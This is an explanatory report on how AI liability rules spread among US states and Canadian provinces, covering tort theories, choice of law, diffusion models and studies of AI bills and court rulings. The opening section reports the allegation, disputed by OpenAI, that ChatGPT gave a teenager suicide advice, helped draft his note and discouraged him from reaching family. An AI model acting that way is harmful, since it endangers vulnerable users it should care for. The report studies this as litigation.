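# How AI liability rules spread across US states and Canadian provinces

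## Who writes liability rules for AI harm, and how a rule can spread

A liability rule determines who must pay for an injury and what the injured person must prove to collect. In North America, US states and Canadian provinces write most of the liability rules that apply to AI. They rarely do so in isolation, because legislators borrow bills from other states and judges read one another's opinions. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, meaning that the earlier choices of some governments influence the choices of others.

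Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that over months of conversation the chatbot gave him advice on suicide, helped him write a note and kept him from reaching out to family and friends (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. According to a law-firm article, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, OpenAI says in its court filing that he had significant risk factors before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot encouraged him more than 100 times to turn to crisis resources or people he trusted.

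### Four ways to make a company pay

Matthew and Maria Raine plead seven claims in their *First Amended Complaint*. Four come from negligence and strict product liability, two bodies of mostly judge-made law. The parents bring two claims under each, one over the design of ChatGPT and one over a failure to warn about it.

To win on negligence, the parents have to prove that OpenAI owed their son a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused his death, and that a loss followed. The evidence therefore concerns OpenAI's conduct, including what its staff knew, what they tested, and why they released the model when they did. Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act, so they did not hold someone else's earlier carelessness legally responsible for the death. Many courts have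 softened that rule, but a defendant can still argue that illness or other people caused the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, likewise predicts that negligence claims over chatbots will depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury. In California, where the Raines sued, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or by showing that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits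 outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof in this way greatly helps a family that has no access to the company's internal tests.

Strict liability depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict liability, and the point is central to 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Courts had already split on this question over social media. The National Law Review contrasts a California state judge's 2023 ruling that Facebook is closer to a service with a federal judge's decision the same year to examine the platforms feature by feature. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, ruled on the question in May 2025, in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used the companion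 app Character.AI. She held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction is hard to apply because the alleged defect in a chatbot is often a tendency to produce certain words.

A legislature can also write the duty into a statute and give injured people a private right of action, meaning the right to sue over a breach. The plaintiff must then prove that the statute covers the defendant, that the defendant broke it, and that the plaintiff suffered the kind of injury it requires, but does not have to show what a reasonable company would have done. The Raines' fifth claim is of this type. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue if they have lost money or property through an unlawful,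 unfair or fraudulent business practice. The law offers little to a bereaved family, since private plaintiffs can win only an injunction and the return of their money.

The same statute gives California's attorney general a different claim, for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general must prove the violations but need not show that any particular person lost anything. The money goes to public funds, so a company can be punished while the family receives nothing. States do sue AI companies on their own behalf. CBS News has reported on Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, and its story *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered a mother's claim against the company in June 2026.

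The Raines' remaining two claims, wrongful death and survival, determine who collects and are not separate theories of fault. The wrongful death claim lets the parents recover for their own loss, and the survival claim lets the estate recover for what Adam could have claimed had he lived.

In November 2026, OpenAI argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If the courts accept that argument, a state's choices about fault and proof will matter much less in cases about what a chatbot said, because state law cannot override the US Constitution.

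### Who makes the rules

In the United States, state courts developed negligence and product liability law case by case, as common law, and state legislatures can change it by statute. Each state's highest court has the final word on that state's law, and federal judges must follow its rulings when they hear these claims. Judge Conway's ruling is a federal judge's reading of Florida law, so it does not bind Florida state courts.

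Legislators have proposed a wide range of liability rules. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, a review by a firm that tracks state legislation, describes bills in Illinois and New York that would treat an AI system as a defective product if it is unreasonably dangerous or lacks adequate warnings. Other proposals would make a system's developer and the business that deploys it jointly liable. Others would instead give companies a safe harbour, or protection from liability, if they follow a risk-management standard such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

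Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights". In this 1867 phrase, "civil rights" means private rights between people, including the right to compensation for an injury. Nine provinces use common law and have generally not adopted strict product liability as a tort, so a victim in Ontario or Alberta usually has to prove carelessness. Quebec has a Civil Code, under which a plaintiff proves fault, injury and a causal link, much as in negligence. The Code also holds manufacturers responsible for safety defects without proof of fault. The Supreme Court of Canada hears appeals from every province and can change the common law of nine of them in one judgment, whereas the US Supreme Court has no such power over state tort law.

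Victims may be able to recover far more in one place than in another, even where both let them sue. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had earlier banned her ChatGPT account over what she wrote there, and she had opened a second one. Families of the victims accuse the company of negligence for not telling the police. In *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026), their lawyer John Rice compares the remedies available in British Columbia and California. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mainly replaces lost financial support, so the parents of a dead child recover almost nothing, while California also compensates them for lost love and companionship. For survivors, Canadian courts limit damages for pain and suffering to roughly C$475,000 as of July 2026. The Supreme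 Court of Canada set this limit at $100,000 in the 1970s, and it has risen with inflation. California has no general limit outside medical malpractice. The largest punitive award in Canadian history, by Mach's account, is $1.5 million, while awards in the United States have reached billions of dollars. Rice has an obvious interest in the comparison, but it rests on published law.

When the company is in one place and the victim in another, a court must decide whose law applies. Lawyers call this choice of law, and it is separate from the question of which court hears the case. Each court uses its own jurisdiction's method for choosing the law, and a US federal court uses the method of the state it sits in. California judges ask whether the two laws really differ, whether each government has an interest in applying its own, and whose interest would suffer more if the other's law governed.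 Many other states look for the place with the most significant relationship to the injury, and courts in Canada's common-law provinces generally apply the law of the place where the wrong happened. The Tumbler Ridge families sued OpenAI in federal court in California, and British Columbia's government sued in the state's courts on 21 September 2026, according to Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). OpenAI wants the families' cases heard in British Columbia and argues that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies headquartered there, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). Even if the cases stay in the US, the court could still apply British Columbia's law of damages, which would remove much of the advantage that Rice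 describes.

### How a rule spreads

Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, define diffusion as interdependent policy making, in which officials react to what officials elsewhere have decided. Similar laws in two places are therefore not enough to show diffusion. If legislators in two states read about Adam Raine and each drafted a chatbot bill without knowing of the other's, the bills might look nearly the same even though neither state had influenced the other. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, known as Galton's problem, of treating governments as independent cases when they are influencing each other.

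Some cases mix borrowing a rule with responding to an event. A British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the bot was a separate legal entity. MultiState calls the ruling a touchstone for lawmakers, and several US states have proposed making companies liable for what their customer-service bots get wrong. A legislator who turned the tribunal's reasoning into a bill borrowed a rule from another government, while one who had only heard about the passenger was responding to an event.

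Most of the literature works with four mechanisms:

- Learning is adopting or avoiding a policy because of the results it had elsewhere, as when a state copies a neighbour's chatbot law after injuries there have fallen.
- Emulation is copying a policy because a respected or similar government has it, whatever its results, as when a state takes over California's wording because California has a name for technology law.
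- Competition is adjusting a policy to gain or keep business that could go elsewhere, as when a state strikes the right to sue from a bill for fear that a developer will build its next office across the border.
- Coercion is pressure from a higher government through law, money or lawsuits, as when a state repeals a liability law because Congress has made a grant depend on the repeal.

The "results" in the definition of learning include how voters react to a policy, which Gilardi and Wasserfallen stress that politicians watch, as well as whether it worked. Their example is the burqa ban in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where almost the only people who wear burqas are rich tourists. The ban won 65.4% of the vote, and politicians in other cantons quickly proposed their own. AI liability looks prone to this kind of learning. The San Francisco suits against OpenAI were still before the court in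 December 2026, so legislators could find out whether a chatbot bill was popular long before they could find out whether it had prevented an injury.

Scholars disagree about whether coercion counts as policy diffusion. Gilardi and Wasserfallen leave it out, because an official who carries out an imposed policy is not weighing another government's choice. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, reply that a theory of diffusion cannot ignore unequal relationships, though among constitutional democracies it should treat that inequality as legal. They also object that researchers measure the four mechanisms with overlapping indicators. Their view of coercion suits the United States better, because Congress can attach conditions to federal money and can displace state law outright (preemption). A federal law that sets a "floor" allows stricter state rules, while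 one that sets a "ceiling" overrides them.

### Three outcomes

Complete spread of a rule leads to convergence, in which rules in different places become alike in subject, duty, and remedy. Fragmentation means that rules on one subject differ enough that a company has to comply with each separately. Under de facto uniformity, the laws still differ, but a developer applies one safeguard everywhere because that is cheaper or simpler than running several versions. The standard precedent is the car industry. Gilardi and Wasserfallen recount that manufacturers adopted California's comparatively strict emission standards because they did not want to lose that market.

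States can pass rules on the same subject but provide different remedies. California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California lets an injured user sue, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. A count of statutes by topic would treat the two laws as matching, but a family like the Raines would have a statutory claim only in California. A single protocol might well satisfy both states. If so, the laws have neither fully converged nor fragmented, because a company could comply the same way in both states but would face different legal consequences for getting the protocol wrong.

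## How the spread of a law is measured, and what AI bills show

California and New York passed their companion chatbot laws in the same year, but the dates alone are not enough to tell whether one legislature was following the other. Both may have reacted to the same news. To tell influence from coincidence, researchers mostly model the timing of adoptions, infer lasting links between states from many laws, or compare the wording of bills.

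### Modelling when states adopt

The standard method is event history analysis. Frances and William Berry first applied it to policy diffusion in a 1990 article on state lotteries, and hundreds of studies have followed, according to Mallinson and Jansa's *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (2025).

The data form a table with one row for each state in each year, beginning in the year the first state adopts the law. The outcome column is 0 in each year before a state adopts and 1 in the year it does. A state has no rows after that year because it can no longer adopt for the first time. If State A adopts a liability rule in 2025, State B adopts it in 2027, and State C has not adopted it when the study ends in December 2028, then State A contributes one row (1), State B contributes three (0, 0, 1), and State C contributes four (0, 0, 0, 0).

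The adoption hazard is the chance that a state which has not yet adopted the rule does so in a given year. Researchers often estimate it with a logit model, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. A simple version is:

$$\ln\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = a_t + b_1\,\text{Party}_{it} + b_2\,\text{Wealth}_{it} + b_3\,\text{Professionalism}_{it} + c\,\text{Peers}_{i,t-1}$$

Here $h_{it}$ is the hazard for state $i$ in year $t$, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. The term $a_t$ raises or lowers the odds for all states together in a given year. The $b$ terms cover internal factors: the governing party, the state's wealth, and how professional its legislature is (roughly, whether members have staff, proper pay and long sessions). "Peers" is the share of comparable states that had adopted by the end of the previous year, so $c$ is the estimate of diffusion.

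If a state's yearly hazard of adopting is 5%, its chance of having adopted after five years is 23%, because its chance of still not having adopted is $0.95^5$, or 0.77. At a 12% hazard, the chance of having adopted is 47%. In the formula, a $c$ of 1.9 would raise the hazard from 5% to about 12% if half of a state's peers adopted, because 1.9 × 0.5 adds 0.95 to the log odds. A change of governing party with a $b_1$ of 0.95 would have exactly the same effect. The outcome data show only whether a state adopted each year, so a researcher can separate the two explanations only if some states gained adopting peers without changing party, or changed party without gaining adopting peers.

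Researchers also have to decide which states count as peers. Most early studies used bordering states. Later ones added states with a similar ideology, and some use a "dyadic" design, in which each row is a pair of states and the outcome is whether one moved towards the other's policy.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, fitted hazard models to 602 laws that states adopted between the 1950s and the 2010s. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states already had. Since then, it has been whether states controlled by the same party had. Controlling for voters' opinions and migration between states cut the effect of geography by nearly half but barely changed the effect of party control. They also looked at states that went from divided government to one party holding the governorship and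 both chambers. Over the last two decades, such a switch made a state more likely to pass laws aligned with that party but had no effect on bipartisan laws. They detected no effect in earlier decades.

DellaVigna and Kim warn that these patterns are mostly descriptive and do not establish causes. A Democratic state that adopts a law after other Democratic states may be copying them, or all of them may be following the same national party agenda.

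### Networks and shared wording

A single law gives researchers only one sequence of adoptions, which is little evidence of which states usually follow which. *Persistent policy pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2015) infers a network of influence among the states from 187 policies. If a state adopts one law soon after California, that probably means nothing, but if it does so on dozens of laws and seldom follows Texas, the algorithm draws a link from California to that state. Researchers can then use these links to define "Peers" in a hazard model. Mallinson and Jansa summarise this work as showing that California and New York tend to set off wide cascades, while Florida, Oregon, Texas and Massachusetts lead more local ones.

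The method needs a long history of adoptions, which AI law lacks. The main public source for such work is the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database (SPID). Its adoption dates run from 1691 to 2017, and its policies average 24 adopting states each, according to *US State Policy Adoption (SPID)*. A researcher who applies a SPID network to chatbot laws therefore has to assume that a state follows the same states on chatbots as it did on seat belts or licensing. SPID also records only whether and when a state adopted a policy, with a one-line description, and leaves out repeals, as DellaVigna and Kim note. The California and New York chatbot laws would each be coded as 1, despite their different remedies. Finally, a link in the network reflects only the order of adoption. If two states want the same laws and one has a faster legislature, the slower one will look like a follower.

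Comparing texts gives more direct evidence of copying. A researcher can count the runs of words that two documents share, or score each pair of sentences for similarity. The main risk is mistaking a common source for direct copying. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts shared runs of five, eight and ten words among documents on AI in schools, but does not use the counts to infer which document copied which. In one example, the same passage appears in Utah's guidance, West Virginia's guidance, and a template from the group TeachAI. Someone who compared only the two states might conclude that one had copied the other.

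The largest published test on AI bills is by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,804 bills (1,564 state, 240 federal) introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. The templates came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and, reportedly, the human resources company Workday. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences of a template, each ten words or longer, had a match of 80% or better in the bill.

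Very few bills matched a template. Twelve matched the Lawyers' Committee's, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's, which is at most 1.4% of the sample. Four of the twelve date from 2023, although the committee released its template only that December. The committee may have borrowed from some of those bills, or later amendments may have made them match its template.

States may still copy one another, since Pham and colleagues searched for only three templates, none of which is another state's statute. The ten-sentence threshold also excluded Connecticut's SB 2, which journalists at The Record had linked to the Workday text. The threshold is poorly suited to liability rules, because a private right of action can be a single sentence. A legislator could copy that sentence from another state without it showing up in the results, or copy forty sentences and remove that one, and the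 bill would score as a near-duplicate.

### What antismoking laws showed about the four mechanisms

Most diffusion studies test only whether a government becomes more likely to adopt a law when its neighbours have. Learning, competition and emulation can all produce that pattern. Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to distinguish between the three in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, which is still the clearest example of how to do it.

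One study followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. It recorded when each city first limited smoking in government buildings, limited smoking in restaurants, and restricted young people's access to tobacco. The data had about 34,000 rows, one for each city, year and type of law. On average, a city without a given type of law had a 1.5% chance of adopting it in a given year, which implies roughly 500 adoptions. The analysis controlled for city traits such as size, income and education, state traits such as smoking rates and tobacco lobbying, and the year.

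They call emulation "imitation". The table lists each measure with its effect when they tested it alone and its logit coefficient when they put all the measures into one model. The last column comes from the same model with the diffusion measures lagged by two years.

| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on odds of adoption, alone | Coefficient, all together | Coefficient, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
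| Learning | Share of the state's population living under local laws of that type | 49% higher for each 10 points | 3.20 | 2.47 |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the law, divided by the city's own | 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) rise | −0.032 | −0.025 |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the state has the law | About three times as high | 0.456 | 0.243 |
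| Coercion | State has its own law | 26% lower | −0.345 | −0.422 |
| Coercion | State law forbids or limits local ones | 94% lower | −2.75 | −2.74 |

The measures have different units, so the coefficients can be compared along a row but not down a column. If a small town sits beside a city five times its size and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, the competition measure is 5.0 for the town and 0.2 for the city, because the town has far more diners to lose.

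The emulation row changes most. When Shipan and Volden added the other mechanisms, the emulation coefficient fell to less than half of what it had been alone, so much of what looked like copying a larger neighbour was a response to what cities across the state were doing. With the two-year lag it fell again, by nearly half, and was barely significant, while the learning and competition coefficients each fell by less than a quarter. Shipan and Volden had predicted this difference because a city that wants to look like its leader acts quickly or moves on, whereas information about results stays useful and nearby cities remain competitors.

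City size also mattered. Having a bigger neighbour with the law raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 people and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at around 1.2 million. The effect of fear of losing business disappeared at about 147,000. Larger cities responded more strongly to the learning measure. State preemption affected large and small cities alike.

In my reading of the design, the learning result is the weakest of these, because Shipan and Volden measured the "opportunity to learn", meaning how many people already lived under an antismoking law, rather than the laws' results. They defended this shortcut by arguing that cities rarely repealed antismoking laws and that health research showed the laws worked. Neither argument can yet be made for AI liability rules, which have almost no track record of preventing injuries. The measure would also rise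 if a statewide campaign pushed many cities to act at once. The preemption result is much stronger, but it does not carry over directly to states and Congress, because states have some constitutional standing against Congress while cities have none against their state.

### What the studies of AI bills found

To repeat this for AI, a researcher first has to decide what counts as an AI bill, and definitions vary widely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private companies. Langehennig and Roney's *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (2026) found 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills, and classed one in four as purely procedural, such as those that set up a task force or ask for a report. A study that counts any AI law as an adoption would treat a state that commissions a report the same as one that lets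 injured users sue.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of diffusion. It covers 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and fits a logit hazard model to each state's first AI law. Two variables measured diffusion by recording whether a bordering state, or an ideologically similar one, had an AI law by the previous year. Neither variable was statistically significant. States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high, and more likely as the years went by. They were also more likely to adopt one when Democrats controlled the whole state government, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

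The difference between parties was much clearer in individual votes. On consumer protection bills, the closest thing in the data to liability rules, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and about 84% for a Republican. Votes on economic development bills showed no consistent party gap.

Later studies disagree about whether geographic proximity affects adoption. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), which uses a dyadic model, finds that economic capacity and professional institutions drive adoption and proximity does not. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, by a team at the University of California, Davis, draws on 1,116 bills and 175 laws from 2020 to 2025 and reports that enactments in neighbouring states significantly predict a state's own. The team calls this finding preliminary. Its data include far more laws than Parinandi and colleagues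 had, but they also cover the years after ChatGPT's release, when legislatures across the country sped up at once. Unless the model controls for that national surge, neighbours' laws would predict a state's own even if legislators paid no attention to neighbouring states.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution analysis of domestic conditions, covers 385 bills. It dates them from January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and to the 2025 session in another. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Two combinations went with a high number of bills: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both.

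In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a follow-up on 386 bills as of 20 October 2025, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of bills on government's own handling of AI had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and an even lower share of those protecting individuals. Liability rules would mostly fall into this last group. Richer states had more of their bills fail. Neither this analysis nor the earlier one measures what other states had done, so they are not evidence for or against diffusion. Denford and colleagues predict that diffusion will remain uneven, but they are extrapolating from conditions within states.

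In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues studied 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026, separating the path to a floor vote from the path to enactment. Referral to a specialist committee was the main hurdle to getting a floor vote, and bipartisan support decided whether a bill then became law. This fits the Brookings account reasonably well. It also suggests why models of enactment might miss real diffusion. If a legislator copies a bill from another state and it dies in committee, the adoption table will not count it.

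A Georgia Tech dissertation from 2025 looks at the bills themselves, including those that died. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found four patterns of similarity:

- the same state reintroducing a bill in a later session
- duplicate bills within one session
- similar rhetoric in different states
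- a limited amount of text that moved to another state in a later session

Only the last looks much like diffusion in the strict sense. Kim concludes that similarity often reflects legislative routine and signalling. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper on what appears to be the same set of bills, describes copying between states as rare and mostly confined to definitions. Kim also found that bills did better when they had more co-sponsors and when the sponsor was aligned with both the legislature and the governor.

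The party divide may be new. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates behind four AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They emailed 7,355 legislators and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%, so the survey is suggestive at best. They found broad support from both parties in those early years, partly because sponsors could choose how to frame AI and which policy area to attach it to. Sponsors had less choice as lobbying became more coordinated and proposals moved from study to regulation. If they are right, the party coefficient in a hazard model changes over time, and an estimate from 2018 to 2022 probably understates party's role now.

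### Few adopters and a common shock

The AI studies find more support for domestic politics than for diffusion, but they are weak evidence against diffusion. The main model of Parinandi and colleagues counts each state only once, so it has at most 27 adoptions for about 15 predictors. A variable for whether a single party controlled the legislature had to be dropped because it predicted adoption perfectly, a common sign of too few events. Inflation has the same value in every state in a given year, so its coefficient is estimated from only about six distinct values.

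Such a study can miss a real effect. Suppose it covers 250 state-years with 25 adoptions, half of those state-years have an adopting neighbour, and having one doubles the odds of adoption. By a rough calculation, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the effect only about a third of the time, even with no other predictors in the model. Shipan and Volden had around 20 times as many adoptions.

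Early estimates can also change as more states act. Mallinson and Jansa say that the early studies they review for journals sometimes include only 8 to 12 adopters, and they name state AI policy as an area where nobody knows how far along the process is. They give the example of medical marijuana laws, which an early study found spread between ideologically similar states. That effect disappeared when Mallinson and a co-author added later adopters. The first states to act also tend to have more resources and wider contacts, so the factors that led them to act may not have the same effect in other states.

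More adopters will help, and their number is growing quickly. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026 more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term. But those laws cover many subjects, and any particular liability rule has far fewer adopters.

Waiting for more data will not fix the common-shock problem. The Raine lawsuit became national news in August 2025, and most legislatures meet in the first months of the year, so many states would have had their first chance to respond in the same spring. A yearly model cannot show which of them acted first. The year term $a_t$ absorbs a shock that hits every state equally, but this one probably did not. If Democratic legislatures reacted more strongly, Democratic states would adopt together, each would have many Democratic peers with the law, and $c$ would come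 out positive even if no state influenced another. A researcher could let the shock have a different effect in each party's states, but with a dozen adopters and two or three sessions, that would leave almost no variation to estimate $c$.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the adoption table. Exact dates of introduction could show whether a sponsor could have drawn on another state's bill, and hearing records sometimes identify the source. Wording is probably the most useful evidence, because a shared news event can explain why two states take up chatbots in the same spring, but not why their bills contain the same unusual definition. The evidence so far suggests that definitions are most of what spreads between states, so wording may reveal little about how remedies spread.

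## How courts adopt liability rules from one another

Bill texts suggest that states borrow definitions from one another more readily than remedies. But courts also create remedies. They made most of the law that the Raines rely on, and they borrow from one another too.

### Waiting for a case

A legislator who likes another state's law can quickly introduce a copy, but a judge must wait for a suit that raises the question, and a state's highest court must usually wait for an appeal as well. If the parties settle, the court doesn't decide the question. When a suitable case reaches the highest court, it can change the law of the whole state in a single opinion, without a committee vote or a governor's signature. The new rule normally applies to the parties in that case, even though their dispute arose before the rule existed.

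State judges cite rulings from other states as persuasive authority, meaning good reasons to decide the same way that do not bind the court. Harris (1985), in *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent Among State Supreme Courts*, treats these citations as one of the main ways state supreme courts develop common policies. He also allows for the sceptical view that judges often decide first and look for supporting citations afterwards.

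The wait for a case affects how one should read adoption dates. Let $p$ be the chance that a suitable case reaches a state's highest court in a given year, and $q$ the chance that the court adopts the rule if it gets one. The adoption hazard is then:

$$h = p \times q$$

Suppose the top courts of a large state and a small state are equally willing to adopt a rule, so that $q$ is 60% in both. If $p$ is 30% in the large state and 5% in the small one, the annual hazards are 18% and 3%. After ten years, the large state has an 86% chance of having adopted the rule and the small one a 26% chance. Someone who looked only at the adoption dates would wrongly conclude that the large state's judges were much more willing to adopt the rule.

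A ruling in one state can make people in another more likely to sue and judges there more likely to adopt the same rule. Robert Bird and Donald Smythe describe three stages in this process in *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2008). An injured person hears that someone in another state won a similar case and goes to a lawyer. The lawyer, who has read the same ruling, decides that the case is worth taking. Only then does a judge consider whether to follow the ruling. If a state adopts a rule soon after its neighbours, the neighbours' rulings may have persuaded the judge, or they may only have prompted someone to sue.

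### *Greenman* and section 402A

Strict product liability is the standard example of a judge-made rule that spread quickly. It began with an injury to William Greenman, who was struck by a piece of wood that flew out of a Shopsmith, a home power tool his wife had given him. Warranty law, which grew out of contract, gave manufacturers technical defences, such as that the buyer had complained too late or had no contract with the manufacturer. In January 1963 the California Supreme Court removed these defences. Justice Roger Traynor held that a manufacturer is liable in tort if it markets a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone.

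The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, was then revising its Restatement of Torts, a summary of tort law in numbered rules with comments. William Prosser, who led the work, had drafted a strict-liability rule for food in 1961 and widened it in 1962 to products for intimate bodily use, such as cosmetics. After *Greenman* he extended it to every product. The rule became section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the Institute approved in 1964 and published in 1965. It makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care and never dealt with the victim.

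Few courts had adopted the strict liability rule in section 402A when the Institute approved it, but many then did so, citing the Restatement as their authority. In 1966, in a case about an exploding beer keg, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court quoted section 402A and adopted its language as state law. By about that year, roughly seven state supreme courts had accepted strict liability. Texas, Oregon, Minnesota and Wisconsin joined them in 1967, and by 1976 the total had passed thirty. Wyoming's court did not follow until 1986. Five states (Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia) never adopted the rule in tort, although some of them reach similar results through warranty law.

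These dates don't distinguish the influence of *Greenman* from that of section 402A, since many courts cited both. I suspect the Restatement did more for uniformity than for speed, because it gave every court the same wording to adopt. The speed also led to political conflict. In *The Tort Revolution*, a history of the period, Drake argues that the judges made a previously nonpolitical subject one that state and federal politicians fought over. In 1995, for example, North Carolina's legislature passed a statute ruling out strict product liability.

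### What studies of courts found

*Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations* (Canon and Baum, 1981) is the main study of how liability rules spread between courts. Canon and Baum traced how state courts adopted 23 new tort doctrines, all favourable to plaintiffs, between 1876 and 1975. They used the order of adoption to measure how innovative each state's courts were, then looked for traits that went with innovativeness. They also used factor analysis to group states with similar patterns of adoption.

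Jack Walker had done much the same for legislatures in 1969 and found regional groupings, but Canon and Baum found none among courts. According to Harris, the order in which courts adopted the doctrines matched neither geographic regions nor the states' political cultures. More populous states had more innovative courts, but industrialisation and urbanisation made no consistent difference once population was held constant. Canon and Baum concluded that doctrines spread very differently from legislation, largely because courts depend on litigants for the opportunity to innovate. In the formula, a larger population raises $p$, and regional leadership would have affected $q$.

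Harris disagreed about regions. He analysed more than 18,000 citations to other states' decisions in 5,976 state supreme court opinions from 1870 to 1970. Courts mostly cited courts that had built up more precedent, and states that exchanged many migrants cited each other more. After 1940, migration was the strongest predictor. Courts did not cite each other more when their states had similar levels of population, industry or urbanisation. Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Judges may prefer to read opinions from culturally related states but still have to wait for a case before they can act on them.

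Bird and Smythe used a method closer to the hazard models that researchers use for statutes. They studied three exceptions to the rule that an American employer may dismiss a worker for any reason, using yearly data on all 50 states from 1978 to 1999. The table shows the exceptions' adoption counts, which others had compiled by 2006, beside those for strict product liability.

| Rule | Early ruling | Later spread |
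|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | California, 1963 | About 7 states by 1966, more than 30 by 1976, 45 in the end |
| No dismissal that violates public policy | California, 1959 | 34 states adopted it between 1979 and 1994; 43 in all |
| Employer bound by its own handbook (implied contract) | Michigan, 1980, the ruling that drew wide publicity | 27 states by 1986; 41 in all |
| No dismissal in bad faith | California and a few others, 1970s and 1980s | 11 states |

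California was early to adopt all four rules, but other states did not always follow quickly, or at all. Its public policy ruling spread widely only after about twenty years, and most states never adopted the bad faith rule.

Bird and Smythe then tested which states' rulings mattered by comparing four groups of peer states: neighbours, states in the same census region, states whose opinions West publishes in the same series of law reports, and states in the same federal circuit (one of the regions covered by the federal appeals courts). Rulings from the same federal circuit generally had the most influence. This is odd because the questions concerned state law and mostly came before state courts. Contact between lawyers and judges may explain it, as federal judges often attend state bar association meetings in their circuit. *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability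 Rule* (2012), their later study of strict liability for manufacturing defects from 1963 to 1987, again found that federal circuits mattered and that ties between courts outweighed economic and political conditions. If AI rulings follow the same pattern, courts in western states such as Oregon, Washington and Arizona should be the first to follow a California decision.

Economic conditions also had no significant effect on the employment rulings, even though the new rules raised employers' costs. This is some evidence that courts respond less than legislatures do to fear of losing business, but a study of 50 states can easily miss a modest effect. The legal reason to expect the same in AI cases is stronger. A company that sells nationwide can be sued wherever its product injures someone, so moving its offices out of a strict state does not protect it from suits there.

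Some rules spread without a clear pattern. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to screen expert testimony for scientific reliability, and each state then had to choose whether to adopt the same standard. Kritzer and Beckstrom (2007), in *Daubert in the States*, found little that systematically explained which state supreme courts did. Unexpectedly, states whose legislatures had passed many limits on tort suits were less likely to adopt it.

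### The American Law Institute's AI project

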